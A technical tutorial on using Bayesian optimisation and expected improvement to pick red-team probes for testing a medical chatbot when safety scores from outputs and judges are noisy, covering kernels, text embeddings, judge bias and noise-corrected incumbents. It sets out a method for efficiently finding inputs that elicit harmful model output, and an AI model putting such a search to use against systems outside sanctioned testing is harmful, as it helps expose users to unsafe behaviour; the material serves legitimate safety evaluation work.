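# Bayesian optimisation with expected improvement for choosing red-team probes when safety scores are noisy

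## Choosing safety probes one at a time under a fixed budget

Bayesian optimisation is a statistical method for finding the input that maximises an unknown function when each evaluation is slow or expensive. Engineers have used it since the 1960s to design physical systems. More recently, chemists have used it to choose laboratory experiments, and machine-learning researchers to tune neural networks. Red-teamers attack an AI system on purpose to find out how it fails. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes artificial intelligence red-teaming as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Red-teamers face a similar problem because they usually have far more ideas for tests than they can pay to run.

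Suppose a team wants to test a medical chatbot, the target model, before release. The team has written 5,000 probes, each a single test input or short scripted interaction to send to the chatbot. A judge, which may be a person or a program, reads the chatbot's output and gives it a safety score, say from 0 for harmless to 10 for severely harmful. The team can afford a budget of 200 rated runs.

Running a model and rating its output both cost money. *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators* (2026) lists the cost of running a language model on thousands of prompts separately from the cost of labelling the results, and labelling can easily cost more. The tests of mental-health dialogue in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) took almost 125,000 model calls, but the largest cost was 218 hours of human evaluation.

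The simplest way to use the 200 runs is to test a random sample of the pool. The sample has a 4% chance (200/5,000) of including the single worst probe. Even if 25 probes are about as bad as the worst, the sample misses all of them about 36% of the time. Random sampling also makes no use of earlier results. Suppose the fortieth probe, in which a user poses as a nurse, gets dangerous dosing advice from the chatbot. The forty-first probe is no more likely to involve a nurse than it was before. A person would try another nurse probe next, and Bayesian optimisation makes this kind of choice by calculation.

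### The loop

*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes the usual procedure. The team first runs a few probes spread over the pool, often chosen at random. It then fits a surrogate, a fast statistical model used to predict scores without running the probes. The surrogate is nearly always a Gaussian process, a probability model over functions. Given the scores so far, it provides a prediction for each of the 5,000 probes (the posterior mean) and the uncertainty around that prediction (the posterior standard deviation).

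An acquisition function then gives each candidate probe a value. The most common one is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate should beat the incumbent (the value a new probe has to beat), counting shortfalls as zero. The team runs the candidate with the highest value, has the output rated, adds the new score to the data and refits the surrogate, repeating these steps until the budget runs out. It then reports one probe, which Frazier allows to be either the one with the highest observed score or the one with the highest posterior mean. When scores are noisy, the probe with the highest observed score may have come first only by chance.

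The kernel, a function that states how strongly the scores of two probes should be related, makes it possible to use 200 scores to predict the results of 4,800 untested probes. Under a typical kernel, probes that lie close together have strongly correlated scores. One bad answer to a nurse therefore raises the predictions for other probes about nurses and dosing, but barely changes the prediction for a probe about sunscreen. If harm does not cluster in this way, the loop has little advantage over a random draw. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) treat the prompts in a benchmark as independent instead of using a kernel. They remark that a Gaussian process could link the prompts, but would require extra assumptions and computation. Independence works for their benchmarks of 15 to 100 prompts because they can run each prompt many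 times. With only 200 runs for a pool of 5,000, it would leave nearly every probe with its initial prediction.

Short histories of Bayesian optimisation usually credit Harold Kushner's work of 1964, then Jonas Močkus's in the 1970s, then the 1998 paper by Donald Jones and colleagues that popularised expected improvement under the name Efficient Global Optimization. Frazier gives roughly this account. Garnett's *Bayesian Optimization* (2023) traces expected improvement to an earlier source in the Soviet literature, a 1971 paper by Vydūnas Šaltenis. On Garnett's reading, Močkus proposed a similar rule that coincides with expected improvement for certain simple models. For safety testing, the treatment of noise matters more than who came first. Kushner's papers dealt with a function observed with noise, but the version that spread came from Jones and colleagues, who were optimising the output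 of computer simulations and took that output to be exact.

### What the standard method takes for granted

Frazier lists the typical properties of problems to which people apply Bayesian optimisation. The objective, which is the function to maximise, is continuous. Its input is a vector of numbers, typically with at most 20 dimensions in successful applications, and the set of allowed inputs is simple. Evaluations take enough resources to limit their number, usually to a few hundred. The objective is a black box with no known structure to exploit, and an evaluation returns a value without any derivatives. The goal is to find the global maximum, not just a local one. Most of the tutorial also assumes that the returned values are exact.

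A red-teaming problem easily meets some of these conditions. Two hundred runs is the right order of magnitude, and one of Frazier's examples of an evaluation that can be repeated only a limited number of times is questioning a human subject, who will tolerate only so many questions. A finite list of probes is a simple set to search, since the team can compute the acquisition function for all 5,000 and choose the probe with the highest value. The target model is a black box to most outside testers.

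Probes fit the continuity and dimension conditions less well, because they are pieces of text. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) handles this by using a pre-trained language model to convert each user input into a vector, called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings should have embeddings that lie near each other. But embeddings commonly have several hundred dimensions, so the tutorial's rule of thumb gives no reason to expect Bayesian optimisation to work well on them.

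The remaining condition is that evaluations are exact, which safety scores plainly are not. Frazier treats noise as an extension in a section on "exotic" problems, but concedes that it is much less exotic than the others there and that many people consider it part of the standard problem. The Gaussian process extends easily to noisy evaluations. The problem is that researchers almost always assume the noise is Gaussian, independent from one evaluation to the next, and has the same variance everywhere.

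### Where the randomness comes from

Run the same probe twice and the score may change, for any of three reasons.

Chatbots normally pick each word partly at random, so the same probe can draw a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. Kher and colleagues point out that a single run reveals little about how often a probe draws a harmful answer. A probe that gets a harmful output 1% of the time and one that gets it 40% of the time will both most likely look safe on the first try. The experiments in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) address the same problem by sampling five outputs per prompt, then trying to predict which prompts will show failures only when sampled more times.

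The judge may also be inconsistent. A tired rater, or a language model that samples its verdict, can give the same output a 6 now and an 8 an hour later.

Judges also differ in how strict they are, for example about medical advice, so the score depends on who rates the output. Training reduces these differences but doesn't eliminate them. The six reviewers retained for the mental-health study still agreed with each other on an average of only about 76% of ratings.

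These sources average out at different rates. Suppose the team runs a probe $m$ times and has each output rated $k$ times, drawing a judge at random for every rating. Write $\sigma_o^2$ for the variance that comes from the sampled output and $\sigma_j^2$ for the variance of a single rating of a fixed output, which takes in both the inconsistency of each judge and the differences between judges. If all the draws are independent, the average score has variance

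$$\frac{\sigma_o^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_j^2}{mk}.$$

Collecting more ratings of the same outputs shrinks only the second term. To shrink the first, the team has to repeat the whole run, and each repeat uses money that could have gone to a new probe. A budget of 200 rated runs covers 200 probes once or 40 probes five times. If one person rates everything, the rating errors are not independent, and that person's strictness does not average out.

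A search should focus on a probe's true score, the average safety score it would get over endless repeated outputs and judgements. If $y$ is the score from one run of probe $x$, the true score is $f(x) = E[y \mid x]$ and the random error is $y - f(x)$. Kher and colleagues define their target in the same way for yes-or-no labels. Their footnote adds that when the judge is itself random, the average describes the entire evaluation pipeline, not the target model alone.

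That footnote deserves more weight than its position suggests. "True" here means free of random error, which is a different thing from correct. Suppose a judge mistakes every polite refusal that mentions a drug for harmful advice. Those refusals will have high true scores, and a thousand repeats will confirm them. This is systematic bias, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out its effect on attack success rates, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. Let $\alpha$ be the real probability of a harmful output, TPR the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. The rate the judge reports is then, on average,

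$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

In their example two target models both fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each. The expected success rates nevertheless come out at 0.60 and 0.46, because the judge makes a different mix of mistakes on the two models. (The 0.60 corresponds to a judge that catches 90% of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones.)

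The same algebra applies to two probes for a single model, where judge error does more damage because a search for the highest score favours probes that trigger false alarms. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that attacks built on strings of nonsense characters may produce garbled replies that common judges wrongly count as successes. An optimiser using such a judge would direct its budget to these attacks, and replication would only shrink the uncertainty around the wrong number. No acquisition function can correct this error, so the judge must be improved or audited against careful human labels.

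### Three different things to look for

Whether expected improvement is the right rule depends first on what the team wants to know. Kher and colleagues compute several summaries from the same runs, and the average can look good even when the worst case is close to total failure. They tested one of OpenAI's smaller models on 100 harmful prompts from the JailbreakBench benchmark, and the model refused most of them more than 95% of the time. Yet with probability 0.9, it refused at least one prompt in the set less than 2% of the time.

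The random sample works well for a team that wants to estimate the overall failure rate. If 5% of outputs are harmful, 200 random runs estimate that figure with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Scores from a search for bad probes would greatly overstate the rate, because the search favours probes likely to produce harmful outputs. Cleverer designs exist for this aim, but they use other rules. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a few expensive human labels with many cheap automatic ones, and corrects for the automatic judge's error rates. Kher and colleagues choose each next prompt to reduce their uncertainty about how many prompts clear a threshold. On two benchmarks of multi-step tasks, this method needed 43–44% fewer runs than spreading them evenly. On JailbreakBench, it saved almost no runs when the threshold was a 95% refusal rate, since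 nearly every prompt behaved alike, but it did save runs at thresholds of 80% or lower.

Many red-teamers would rather have a long and varied list of failures. *RedTopic* (2025) defines practical red-teaming as uncovering "diverse vulnerabilities" within a limited probing budget, and Lee and colleagues have the same goal. Garnett discusses the related problem of active search, which aims to make as many discoveries as possible within a budget. Each discovery adds one to the total, however many came before. Lee and colleagues adapt expected improvement to their goal. They subtract a penalty for similarity to failures already found, and they cap earlier scores at the failure threshold when setting the incumbent, so that a new failure can count even if it is no worse than the earlier ones.

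The remaining aim is to find the single worst probe, which requires deciding what "worst" means. A probe that always scores 4 has a higher true score than one that scores 10 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, but an attacker who can retry will prefer the second. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the effect of retrying with an attack that works once in a hundred attempts, which has a 0.98 probability of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. With yes-or-no scores, the conflict disappears because the probe most likely to succeed on a single try is also the most likely to succeed at least once in any given number of tries.

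Expected improvement is designed to find the probe with the highest true score, so it counts only gains over the incumbent, the best probe found so far. Once the medical team has a probe with a true score of 9, a second probe with the same true score counts as no improvement, even if it covers a quite different subject.

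## How expected improvement picks the next probe when scores are exact

To calculate expected improvement, a team needs a probability distribution for the true score of every untested probe, which Gaussian process regression supplies. A single predicted score is not enough, because a probe with a middling prediction may still have a fair chance of scoring worse than anything found so far. Suppose for now that every run returns the true score exactly, with no randomness from the target model or the judge.

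An example with four probes shows the arithmetic. Each probe has a position on a line, and its harm score can range from 0 to 1. The team has run probe A at position 0, which scored 0.50, and probe B at position 2, which scored 0.20. It has one run left, which it can use on probe C at position −1, probe D at position 10, or probe A again.

### Predicting the untested probes

Before seeing any data, Gaussian process regression treats the true scores of all the probes as one draw from a multivariate normal distribution, which extends the bell curve to several quantities that vary together. Two functions define this distribution. The prior mean $\mu_0(x)$ is the score to expect from probe $x$ before any runs, and is often the same constant for every probe. The kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance between the scores of two probes. In the example, the prior mean is 0.3 and the kernel is

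$$k(x,x') = 0.04\,\exp(-d^2/2),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the probes. The covariance of a probe with itself is its variance, so every probe starts with a prediction of 0.3 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.04} = 0.2$. A and C are one unit apart, which gives their scores a correlation of $e^{-1/2} = 0.607$. The correlation between A and D is practically zero.

Bayes' rule then updates the distribution. With a single score the formulas are short, and Frazier and Wang (2015), in *Bayesian optimization for materials design*, use them to build intuition:

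$$\mu_1(x) = \mu_0(x) + \frac{k(x,x_1)}{k(x_1,x_1)}\big(f(x_1)-\mu_0(x_1)\big), \qquad \sigma_1^2(x) = k(x,x)\,(1-\rho^2),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores of $x$ and $x_1$. A scored 0.20 above its prior mean. The prediction for C rises by 0.607 of that surprise, to 0.421, and its standard deviation falls from 0.200 to 0.159.

With several scores, the calculation has to allow for overlap, since two neighbouring probes partly provide the same information. Write $X$ for the list of tested probes, $f(X)$ for their scores, $k(x,X)$ for the row of covariances between $x$ and each tested probe, and $K$ for the matrix of covariances among the tested probes. The posterior mean and variance are

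$$\mu_n(x) = \mu_0(x) + k(x,X)\,K^{-1}\big(f(X)-\mu_0(X)\big),$$

$$\sigma_n^2(x) = k(x,x) - k(x,X)\,K^{-1}k(X,x).$$

Including B changes the prediction for C to 0.430 and its standard deviation to 0.158. B's low score raises the prediction for C because, given B's score alone, the prediction for A would have been 0.286, so A's score of 0.50 is 0.214 above its prediction instead of 0.20. C is close to A and far from B, so most of that larger gap is added to C's prediction. D is too far from A and B for their scores to affect it, so its prediction stays at 0.300 with a standard deviation of 0.200.

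The variance formula contains no scores, so for a fixed kernel, the uncertainty about a probe depends only on which other probes the team has run.

### Choosing a kernel and fitting it

The example uses the Gaussian kernel, also called the squared exponential. Its general form is $\alpha\exp(-d^2/2\ell^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between two probes and $\alpha$ is the prior variance. The lengthscale $\ell$, which is 1 in the example, sets how far apart two probes must be before their scores become nearly unrelated. This kernel assumes the function is extremely smooth, with derivatives of every order.

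The Matérn kernel relaxes that assumption through an extra parameter $\nu$. As Frazier and Wang explain, the function has $k$ derivatives (in an average sense) only if $\nu$ is greater than $k$, and the kernel approaches the Gaussian one as $\nu$ grows. A common choice is $\nu = 5/2$, which allows two derivatives and has the simple form

$$k(x,x') = \alpha\left(1+\sqrt5\,r+\tfrac{5}{3}r^2\right)e^{-\sqrt5\,r}, \qquad r = d/\ell.$$

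At a distance of one lengthscale, it gives a correlation of 0.524, against 0.607 for the Gaussian kernel. The choice of lengthscale usually makes a bigger difference. Here are the predictions for C from the same two scores under three lengthscales, with the probability density of those scores relative to a lengthscale of 1:

| Lengthscale | Posterior mean of C | Posterior standard deviation of C | Relative likelihood |
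|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.327 | 0.198 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.430 | 0.158 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.599 | 0.041 | 0.19 |

At a lengthscale of 3, the surrogate fits the drop from A to B as part of a smooth slope and extends that slope beyond A. From only two scores, it predicts with a small standard deviation that C is worse than either tested probe.

Frazier describes three ways of setting these parameters. Maximum likelihood picks the values that make the observed scores most probable, by maximising

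$$-\tfrac12\big(f(X)-\mu_0(X)\big)^{\!\top}K^{-1}\big(f(X)-\mu_0(X)\big)-\tfrac12\log|K|-\tfrac n2\log 2\pi.$$

The first term penalises parameters that fit the scores poorly, and the second penalises parameters that spread probability over too many possible patterns of scores. In the example, with the other parameters fixed, maximum likelihood pushes the lengthscale towards zero, because A scored above the prior mean and B below it, and any positive correlation makes such a pair less likely. At a lengthscale of zero, no probe provides information about any other, so the search picks probes at random.

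Maximum a posteriori estimation prevents this by adding a prior distribution that gives little weight to unreasonable parameter values. The fully Bayesian approach averages the predictions over many parameter values instead of picking one, and weights each value by how plausible it is given the data. If the three lengthscales in the table start out equally plausible, their weights after the two scores are about 47%, 44% and 8%. Real problems have too many possible values to list, so software draws a random sample.

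### Turning text into points

Real probes have no position on a line, so the kernel uses the distance between their embeddings as $d$. Lee and colleagues used a Matérn kernel and fitted it by maximum a posteriori estimation.

The method then relies on nearby embeddings having similar scores. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind system for testing generative models, relies on the same idea when it predicts that an input will probably fail because it resembles known failures. This works only if two conditions hold, and neither is guaranteed. The embedding must place probes that affect the target model in similar ways close together, and the target model's behaviour must change gradually as the wording changes.

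Sentences with opposite meanings can have very similar embeddings. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives the example of "I go to school" and "I do not go to school". A medical team might have one probe that asks which painkillers are safe with a blood thinner and another that asks which are not. The two probes' scores could easily differ, but a kernel on the embeddings would treat the probes as near-duplicates.

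The target model's behaviour can also change abruptly between similar prompts. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) took 2,000 prompts from existing test sets and generated five paraphrases of each, filtering for prompts that were harmless but could look risky. They ran several language models at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove the random choice of words. The models still accepted some wordings and refused close paraphrases. These jumps are in the true score, so running each prompt more often would not smooth them out. The test probably shows the problem near its worst, because the filter selected prompts of intermediate risk and a yes-or-no refusal changes more sharply than a graded harm score. But red teams often care about probes near the edge of refusal.

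*A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026), which used embeddings of responses instead of prompts, found that closeness to the average safe response predicted safety weakly, or even in the wrong direction, for all four embedding models tested. Comparing responses with an explicit reference set improved the ranking, and an unlabelled set helped only to the extent that it contained unsafe responses. Red-teamers may face a similar difficulty early in a search. If the first ten probes all score 0, the surrogate can indicate which regions look safe, but not where harm increases.

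The best evidence that embeddings can still guide a search comes from work on choosing prompts for accuracy. In *Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection*, Schneider, Wistuba and colleagues (2024) searched pools of 250 prompts for the one that gave a language model the fewest errors on a task. They used embeddings of 768 numbers and calculated expected improvement for every prompt in the pool. The budget covered 25 full evaluations, the first ten on random prompts. They scaled the errors so that the best prompt in the pool scored 0 and the worst scored 1. Averaged over ten tasks and three language models, an ordinary Gaussian process barely improved on random search, with a final test error of 0.211 compared with 0.214. A Gaussian process with priors adjusted for the number of dimensions reached 0.185. A version that learned to compress the embeddings to ten numbers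 lowered the error by another 8%.

These pools were easier to model than a typical collection of red-team probes because each combined five instructions with 50 sets of worked examples, so many prompts shared much of their text. In *Predicting from Strings*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also got results comparable to the best Gaussian process methods by feeding language-model embeddings to a different kind of predictor. Their tasks included tuning machine-learning systems, where the text is a list of settings, not a conversation.

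The adjusted priors helped because distances grow with the number of dimensions. If points are spread evenly at random, with every coordinate between 0 and 1, the average squared distance between two points is 1/3 in two dimensions and 128 in 768 dimensions. At these distances, a Gaussian kernel with a lengthscale of 1 gives a correlation of 0.85 in two dimensions and about $10^{-28}$ in 768. Nearly every untested probe would then keep its initial prediction. *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi, 2024) solves this by moving the prior towards longer lengthscales as the number of dimensions grows. Multiplying the lengthscale by $\sqrt{768}$ raises the correlation at a squared distance of 128 to 0.92. On several high-dimensional tasks, standard Bayesian optimisation with this change clearly beat methods designed for such tasks.

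Many systems, including the one built by Lee and colleagues, also fit a separate lengthscale for each coordinate. That means estimating 768 lengthscales from a few dozen scores. Tang, Muthyala and Paulson (2026), in *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions*, prove that the likelihood depends on the lengthscales only through the distances between pairs of tested points. With 39 tested probes there are 741 pairs, fewer than the 768 lengthscales. Some changes to the lengthscales must therefore leave the likelihood the same, so only the prior distinguishes between these settings, even though they generally give different predictions for new probes. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) shows the extreme case, in which maximum a posteriori fitting to a single observation returns the most probable value under the prior.

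Tang and colleagues suggest fitting one lengthscale for all coordinates. They tested this on simulated 100-dimensional functions in which each dimension had its own lengthscale. Although the simpler model was wrong by design, it found better values at three moderate levels of variation between the lengthscales. Separate lengthscales did better only when the variation was more extreme, and in the most extreme setting the possible lengthscales spanned a factor of 199. On six more realistic tasks, such as controlling simulated robots, the results were mixed but mostly favoured one lengthscale or showed little difference. None of these tasks used text probes. One shared lengthscale is a sensible starting point for a team with 200 scores, but the choice of kernel in high dimensions is far from settled. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) argues for an even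 simpler linear kernel, which standard references discourage.

A team with enough past results can avoid relying on text similarity. Where several earlier models have answered the same questions, Huang and colleagues estimate the covariance between two questions from those models' scores. Two questions that the earlier models tended to fail together get a high covariance, even if their wording is very different. As evidence, they plot covariances for five models on four sets of reasoning and knowledge questions, and find groups of questions whose scores rise and fall together. Five models are very few for estimating covariances, and the plots include only the questions with the highest and lowest average covariance, so chance and selection could account for part of the pattern. For questions without past scores, Huang and colleagues use a Matérn kernel on embeddings.

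A team can check the fit on its own data, whichever kernel it uses. Frazier and Wang recommend leaving out each score in turn, predicting it from the others and checking that about 95% of the scores fall within two standard deviations of their predictions. They consider accurate uncertainty estimates more important than accurate predictions. The search can run a probe whose prediction has a large standard deviation, but it may never run a dangerous probe if the surrogate wrongly gives it a low prediction and a small standard deviation.

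### One run left

Frazier derives expected improvement from a thought experiment in which the team has one run left and may report only a probe that it has run. The reporting restriction suits red-teaming, where a finding usually needs a transcript that other people can read.

If the team stopped now, it would report the tested probe with the highest score. Call this score $f_n^*$, the incumbent, which is 0.50 in the example. If the team instead runs probe $x$, it will report $x$ when $f(x)$ is higher than $f_n^*$, and otherwise stay with its earlier choice. The last run therefore raises the reported score by $\max(f(x)-f_n^*,\,0)$. The team doesn't know $f(x)$ in advance, but it has a distribution for it, so it can average over the possible values:

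$$\text{EI}_n(x) = E_n\big[\max(f(x)-f_n^*,\,0)\big].$$

The average has an exact formula. Write $\Delta = \mu_n(x)-f_n^*$ for the predicted gain, which may be negative, and $z = \Delta/\sigma_n(x)$. The posterior distribution of $f(x)$ is normal, so $f(x) - f_n^* = \Delta + \sigma_n(x)\,u$, where $u$ is a standard normal variable. The improvement is positive when $u > -z$, and hence

$$\text{EI}_n(x) = \int_{-z}^{\infty}\big(\Delta+\sigma_n(x)\,u\big)\,\varphi(u)\,du = \Delta\,\Phi(z)+\sigma_n(x)\,\varphi(z).$$

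Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The last step uses the symmetry of $\varphi$ and the identity $\varphi'(u) = -u\,\varphi(u)$.

Frazier and Wang give the same formula. The version printed in Frazier's 2018 tutorial has an error in its last term, where $\Phi(\Delta/\sigma)$ should be $\Phi(-|\Delta|/\sigma)$. The error changes the result only when the prediction is above the incumbent, but the change can be serious. With a lengthscale of 3, C has an expected improvement of 0.099, but the printed formula gives 0.002.

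With the original lengthscale of 1, the predicted gain for C is $0.430-0.500 = -0.070$ and $z$ is −0.439. The two terms of the formula are −0.023 and 0.057, which add up to 0.034. The same calculation for the other options gives:

| Next run | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Chance of beating 0.50 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.430 | 0.158 | 33% | 0.034 |
| D | 0.300 | 0.200 | 16% | 0.017 |
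| A again | 0.500 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The team runs C because it is twice as likely as D to beat A, and the average margin when a probe does beat A is about 0.10 for each.

A small increase in the posterior mean raises expected improvement by about $\Phi(z)$ times that increase, and a small increase in the posterior standard deviation raises it by about $\varphi(z)$ times that increase. For D these rates are 0.16 and 0.24, so a small increase in its standard deviation would raise its expected improvement more than an equal increase in its mean. With the same mean, D would have the same expected improvement as C if its standard deviation were about 0.265 instead of 0.200.

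Another candidate is a close paraphrase of A at position −0.1. Its predicted score is 0.502, the highest of any candidate, and it has a 54% chance of beating A. A rule based only on the predicted score, or only on the chance of any improvement, would choose it. But its standard deviation is just 0.019, so it is unlikely to beat A by much, and its expected improvement is 0.009, about a quarter of C's. Expected improvement therefore avoids using the whole budget on rewordings of one bad probe, as long as the kernel correctly treats rewordings as similar.

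Uncertainty about the kernel also affects the choice. Averaging over the three lengthscales in the earlier table gives C an expected improvement of 0.033, almost the same as before. A quarter of that comes from the lengthscale of 3, which has only 8% of the weight.

### Why the rule is optimal only for the last run

Frazier and Wang list the assumptions under which no probe has a higher expected value than the one expected improvement picks: the team has a single run left, scores are exact, and the team will report a probe it has tested. The result also assumes that the Gaussian process describes the scores correctly. In practice the team applies the rule at every step, even with 150 runs left, when the argument from the thought experiment no longer holds.

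An early run can be useful even if it finds nothing worse than the incumbent, because it improves later choices. Suppose 300 untested probes lie close to D and none lie close to C. Running D would make the predictions for all 300 more certain. Expected improvement does not include this benefit because it measures only the expected gain from the next run.

Finding the best plan for several runs means considering every score the next run might return, the best run to follow each score, and so on to the end of the budget. With 5,000 probes and 11 possible scores, looking just three runs ahead produces about 170 trillion branches. Researchers have developed approximations, but Frazier calls the full calculation extremely challenging in practice. Expected improvement is popular because it is easy to compute and usually performs well, but being optimal for one step does not prove that it makes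 the best use of a whole budget.

### Where the calculation needs exact scores

The formula subtracts the incumbent, so the team must know its value. With exact scores, the team can read 0.50 off its list of results. If A's score came from one random output and one judgement, its true score might be 0.35 or 0.60, and the team would not know which number to subtract.

When scores are exact, no uncertainty remains about a tested probe. At A, the posterior mean equals the observed score and the posterior variance is $0.04-0.04=0$, so repeating A is worth nothing. Including a repeated run would also make the formulas fail, because $K$ would have two identical rows and could not be inverted. Frazier and Wang note that the team can safely drop the duplicate when scores are exact. With random scores, a second run of A could show that 0.50 was a fluke.

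Finally, in the thought experiment, the last run is worth the amount by which it raises the score of the probe the team reports. This works when scores are exact because the tested probe with the highest observed score also has the highest true score. When scores are noisy, these can be two different probes.

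## What noise breaks in expected improvement, and the formulas that replace it

Suppose the scores of 0.50 for probe A and 0.20 for probe B each came from one run, and another run of either probe would usually give a different score. Handling this noise requires only a small change to the Gaussian process but a larger one to expected improvement. Researchers have proposed several replacements for expected improvement, which lead to different choices of what to run next even in the four-probe example.

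### Adding noise to the surrogate

The usual model is $y = f(x) + \varepsilon$, where $y$ is the observed score and the errors $\varepsilon$ are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and the same variance $\lambda^2$ for every probe. Safety scores often violate these assumptions, but this model is the simplest place to start. For one run with one rating, $\lambda^2$ is the output variance plus the rating variance.

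Frazier and Wang derive the new predictions by treating the list of observed scores as a sum of two independent normal vectors. The true scores have covariance matrix $K$, and the errors have covariance matrix $\lambda^2 I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Covariances of independent vectors add, so the observed scores have covariance $K+\lambda^2 I$. The errors are unrelated to the true score of any probe, so $k(x,X)$ stays the same. The posterior mean and variance become

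$$\mu_n(x) = \mu_0(x) + k(x,X)\,(K+\lambda^2 I)^{-1}\big(y-\mu_0(X)\big),$$

$$\sigma_n^2(x) = k(x,x) - k(x,X)\,(K+\lambda^2 I)^{-1}k(X,x).$$

The only difference from the exact-score formulas is the extra $\lambda^2$ in each diagonal entry of the matrix. In practice the team doesn't know $\lambda^2$ and estimates it together with the kernel's parameters.

Suppose the noise in the example has a standard deviation of 0.2, the same as the prior standard deviation of a true score. A scored 0.20 above its prior mean, and we now attribute about half of that difference to its true score and the rest to noise.

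| Probe | Prediction with exact scores | Prediction with noisy scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500, standard deviation 0 | 0.396, standard deviation 0.141 |
| B | 0.200, standard deviation 0 | 0.257, standard deviation 0.141 |
| C | 0.430, standard deviation 0.158 | 0.362, standard deviation 0.181 |
| D | 0.300, standard deviation 0.200 | 0.300, standard deviation 0.200 |

The added diagonal makes the matrix invertible even when two rows refer to the same probe, so a probe can now be run more than once. Averaging the scores from $m$ runs of a probe has the same effect as one run with noise variance $\lambda^2/m$. A second run of A would reduce A's standard deviation from 0.141 to 0.115, whatever the score.

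The check that leaves out each probe in turn also needs adjusting. Frazier and Wang check whether the average of a probe's $m$ scores is within $2\sqrt{\sigma^2+\lambda^2/m}$ of the prediction, where $\sigma$ is the surrogate's standard deviation without that probe's scores. About 95% of the averages should be.

### The highest score is partly luck

Ordinary expected improvement subtracts $f_n^*$, the highest true score among the tested probes, from $f(x)$, the true score of a candidate probe $x$. When scores are noisy, the team doesn't know $f_n^*$, and running $x$ returns only a noisy version of $f(x)$.

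The highest observed score, an obvious substitute for $f_n^*$, is usually too high. Suppose the team runs 50 probes that all have a true score of 0.3, with a noise standard deviation of 0.2. The largest of 50 independent standard normal draws averages about 2.25, so the highest score averages $0.3 + 2.25 \times 0.2 = 0.75$. Rerunning the winning probe would give 0.3 on average. With 200 probes, the highest score would average 0.85. If the team instead used those 200 runs to test 40 probes five times each and averaged each probe's scores, the highest of those averages would be about 0.49, still well above 0.3.

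An inflated incumbent distorts the search as well as the final report. Suppose the surrogate predicts 0.5 for an untested probe, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the best tested probe has a true score of 0.3, the expected improvement is 0.20, but if noise has inflated that probe's score to 0.75, the calculated value falls to 0.0002. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Design of Expected Improvement for Continuous Simulation Optimization*, warn that a lucky score can make real improvements look unlikely. The error can also change how the candidates rank, even though all of them are compared with the same incumbent. As the incumbent rises, the ranking depends more on uncertainty, because only very uncertain probes still have a reasonable chance of beating it.

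### Putting an estimate in place of the incumbent

The simplest repair keeps the exact-score formula and replaces $f_n^*$ with an estimate. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement*, analyse three common estimates. Written for a search for the highest score, they are:

- the best observation, $\max_{i\le n} y_i$
- the best posterior mean among tested probes, $\max_{i\le n}\mu_n(x_i)$
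- the best posterior mean anywhere, $\max_x \mu_n(x)$

In the example, the best observation is 0.50 and both posterior means are 0.396. The two means would differ slightly if the pool included the close paraphrase of A at position −0.1, whose posterior mean is 0.397. Earlier authors called the best observation "brittle", and the regret proofs in the same paper also favour the two posterior means.

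Posterior means discount lucky scores. If the Gaussian process describes the scores and the noise correctly, a probe's posterior mean is an unbiased prediction of its true score, even when the team picks the highest of many. This guarantee fails if the prior is wrong. For the 50 identical probes, a surrogate that assumes a prior standard deviation of 0.2 and no correlation gives a highest posterior mean of about 0.525 on average. Fitting the prior variance should reduce this error if the team knows the noise variance, because noise alone accounts for the variation in the scores.

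To write the resulting rules compactly, let $h(z) = z\,\Phi(z)+\varphi(z)$. With an estimated incumbent $m$, plug-in expected improvement is

$$\sigma_n(x)\;h\!\left(\frac{\mu_n(x)-m}{\sigma_n(x)}\right).$$

With the best tested posterior mean, $m = 0.396$, the rule gives 0.0564 for C, 0.0563 for a repeat of A and 0.0408 for D. With the best observation instead, these values fall to 0.0232, 0.0190 and 0.0167. C scores highest in both versions, but in the first it leads a repeat of A by only 0.0001.

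The value for A comes from an inconsistency in the formula. It treats the incumbent, 0.396, as a fixed number, although this is only an estimate of A's true score. When A is the candidate, it treats that same score as uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.141, and so assigns A a 50% chance of beating itself. Repeating A may well be useful, but this calculation doesn't measure how useful.

The same mistake inflates the expected improvement of the incumbent's close neighbours. With exact scores, the paraphrase of A had a quarter of C's expected improvement. When the scores are noisy and the incumbent is the best posterior mean among tested probes, the paraphrase's expected improvement is 0.0571, the highest of any candidate. The rule would therefore choose to run a near-duplicate of A, even though the kernel correctly assigns the two a high similarity. Letham, Karrer and colleagues (2017),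 in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments*, observed similar clustering when they measured improvement against a posterior mean.

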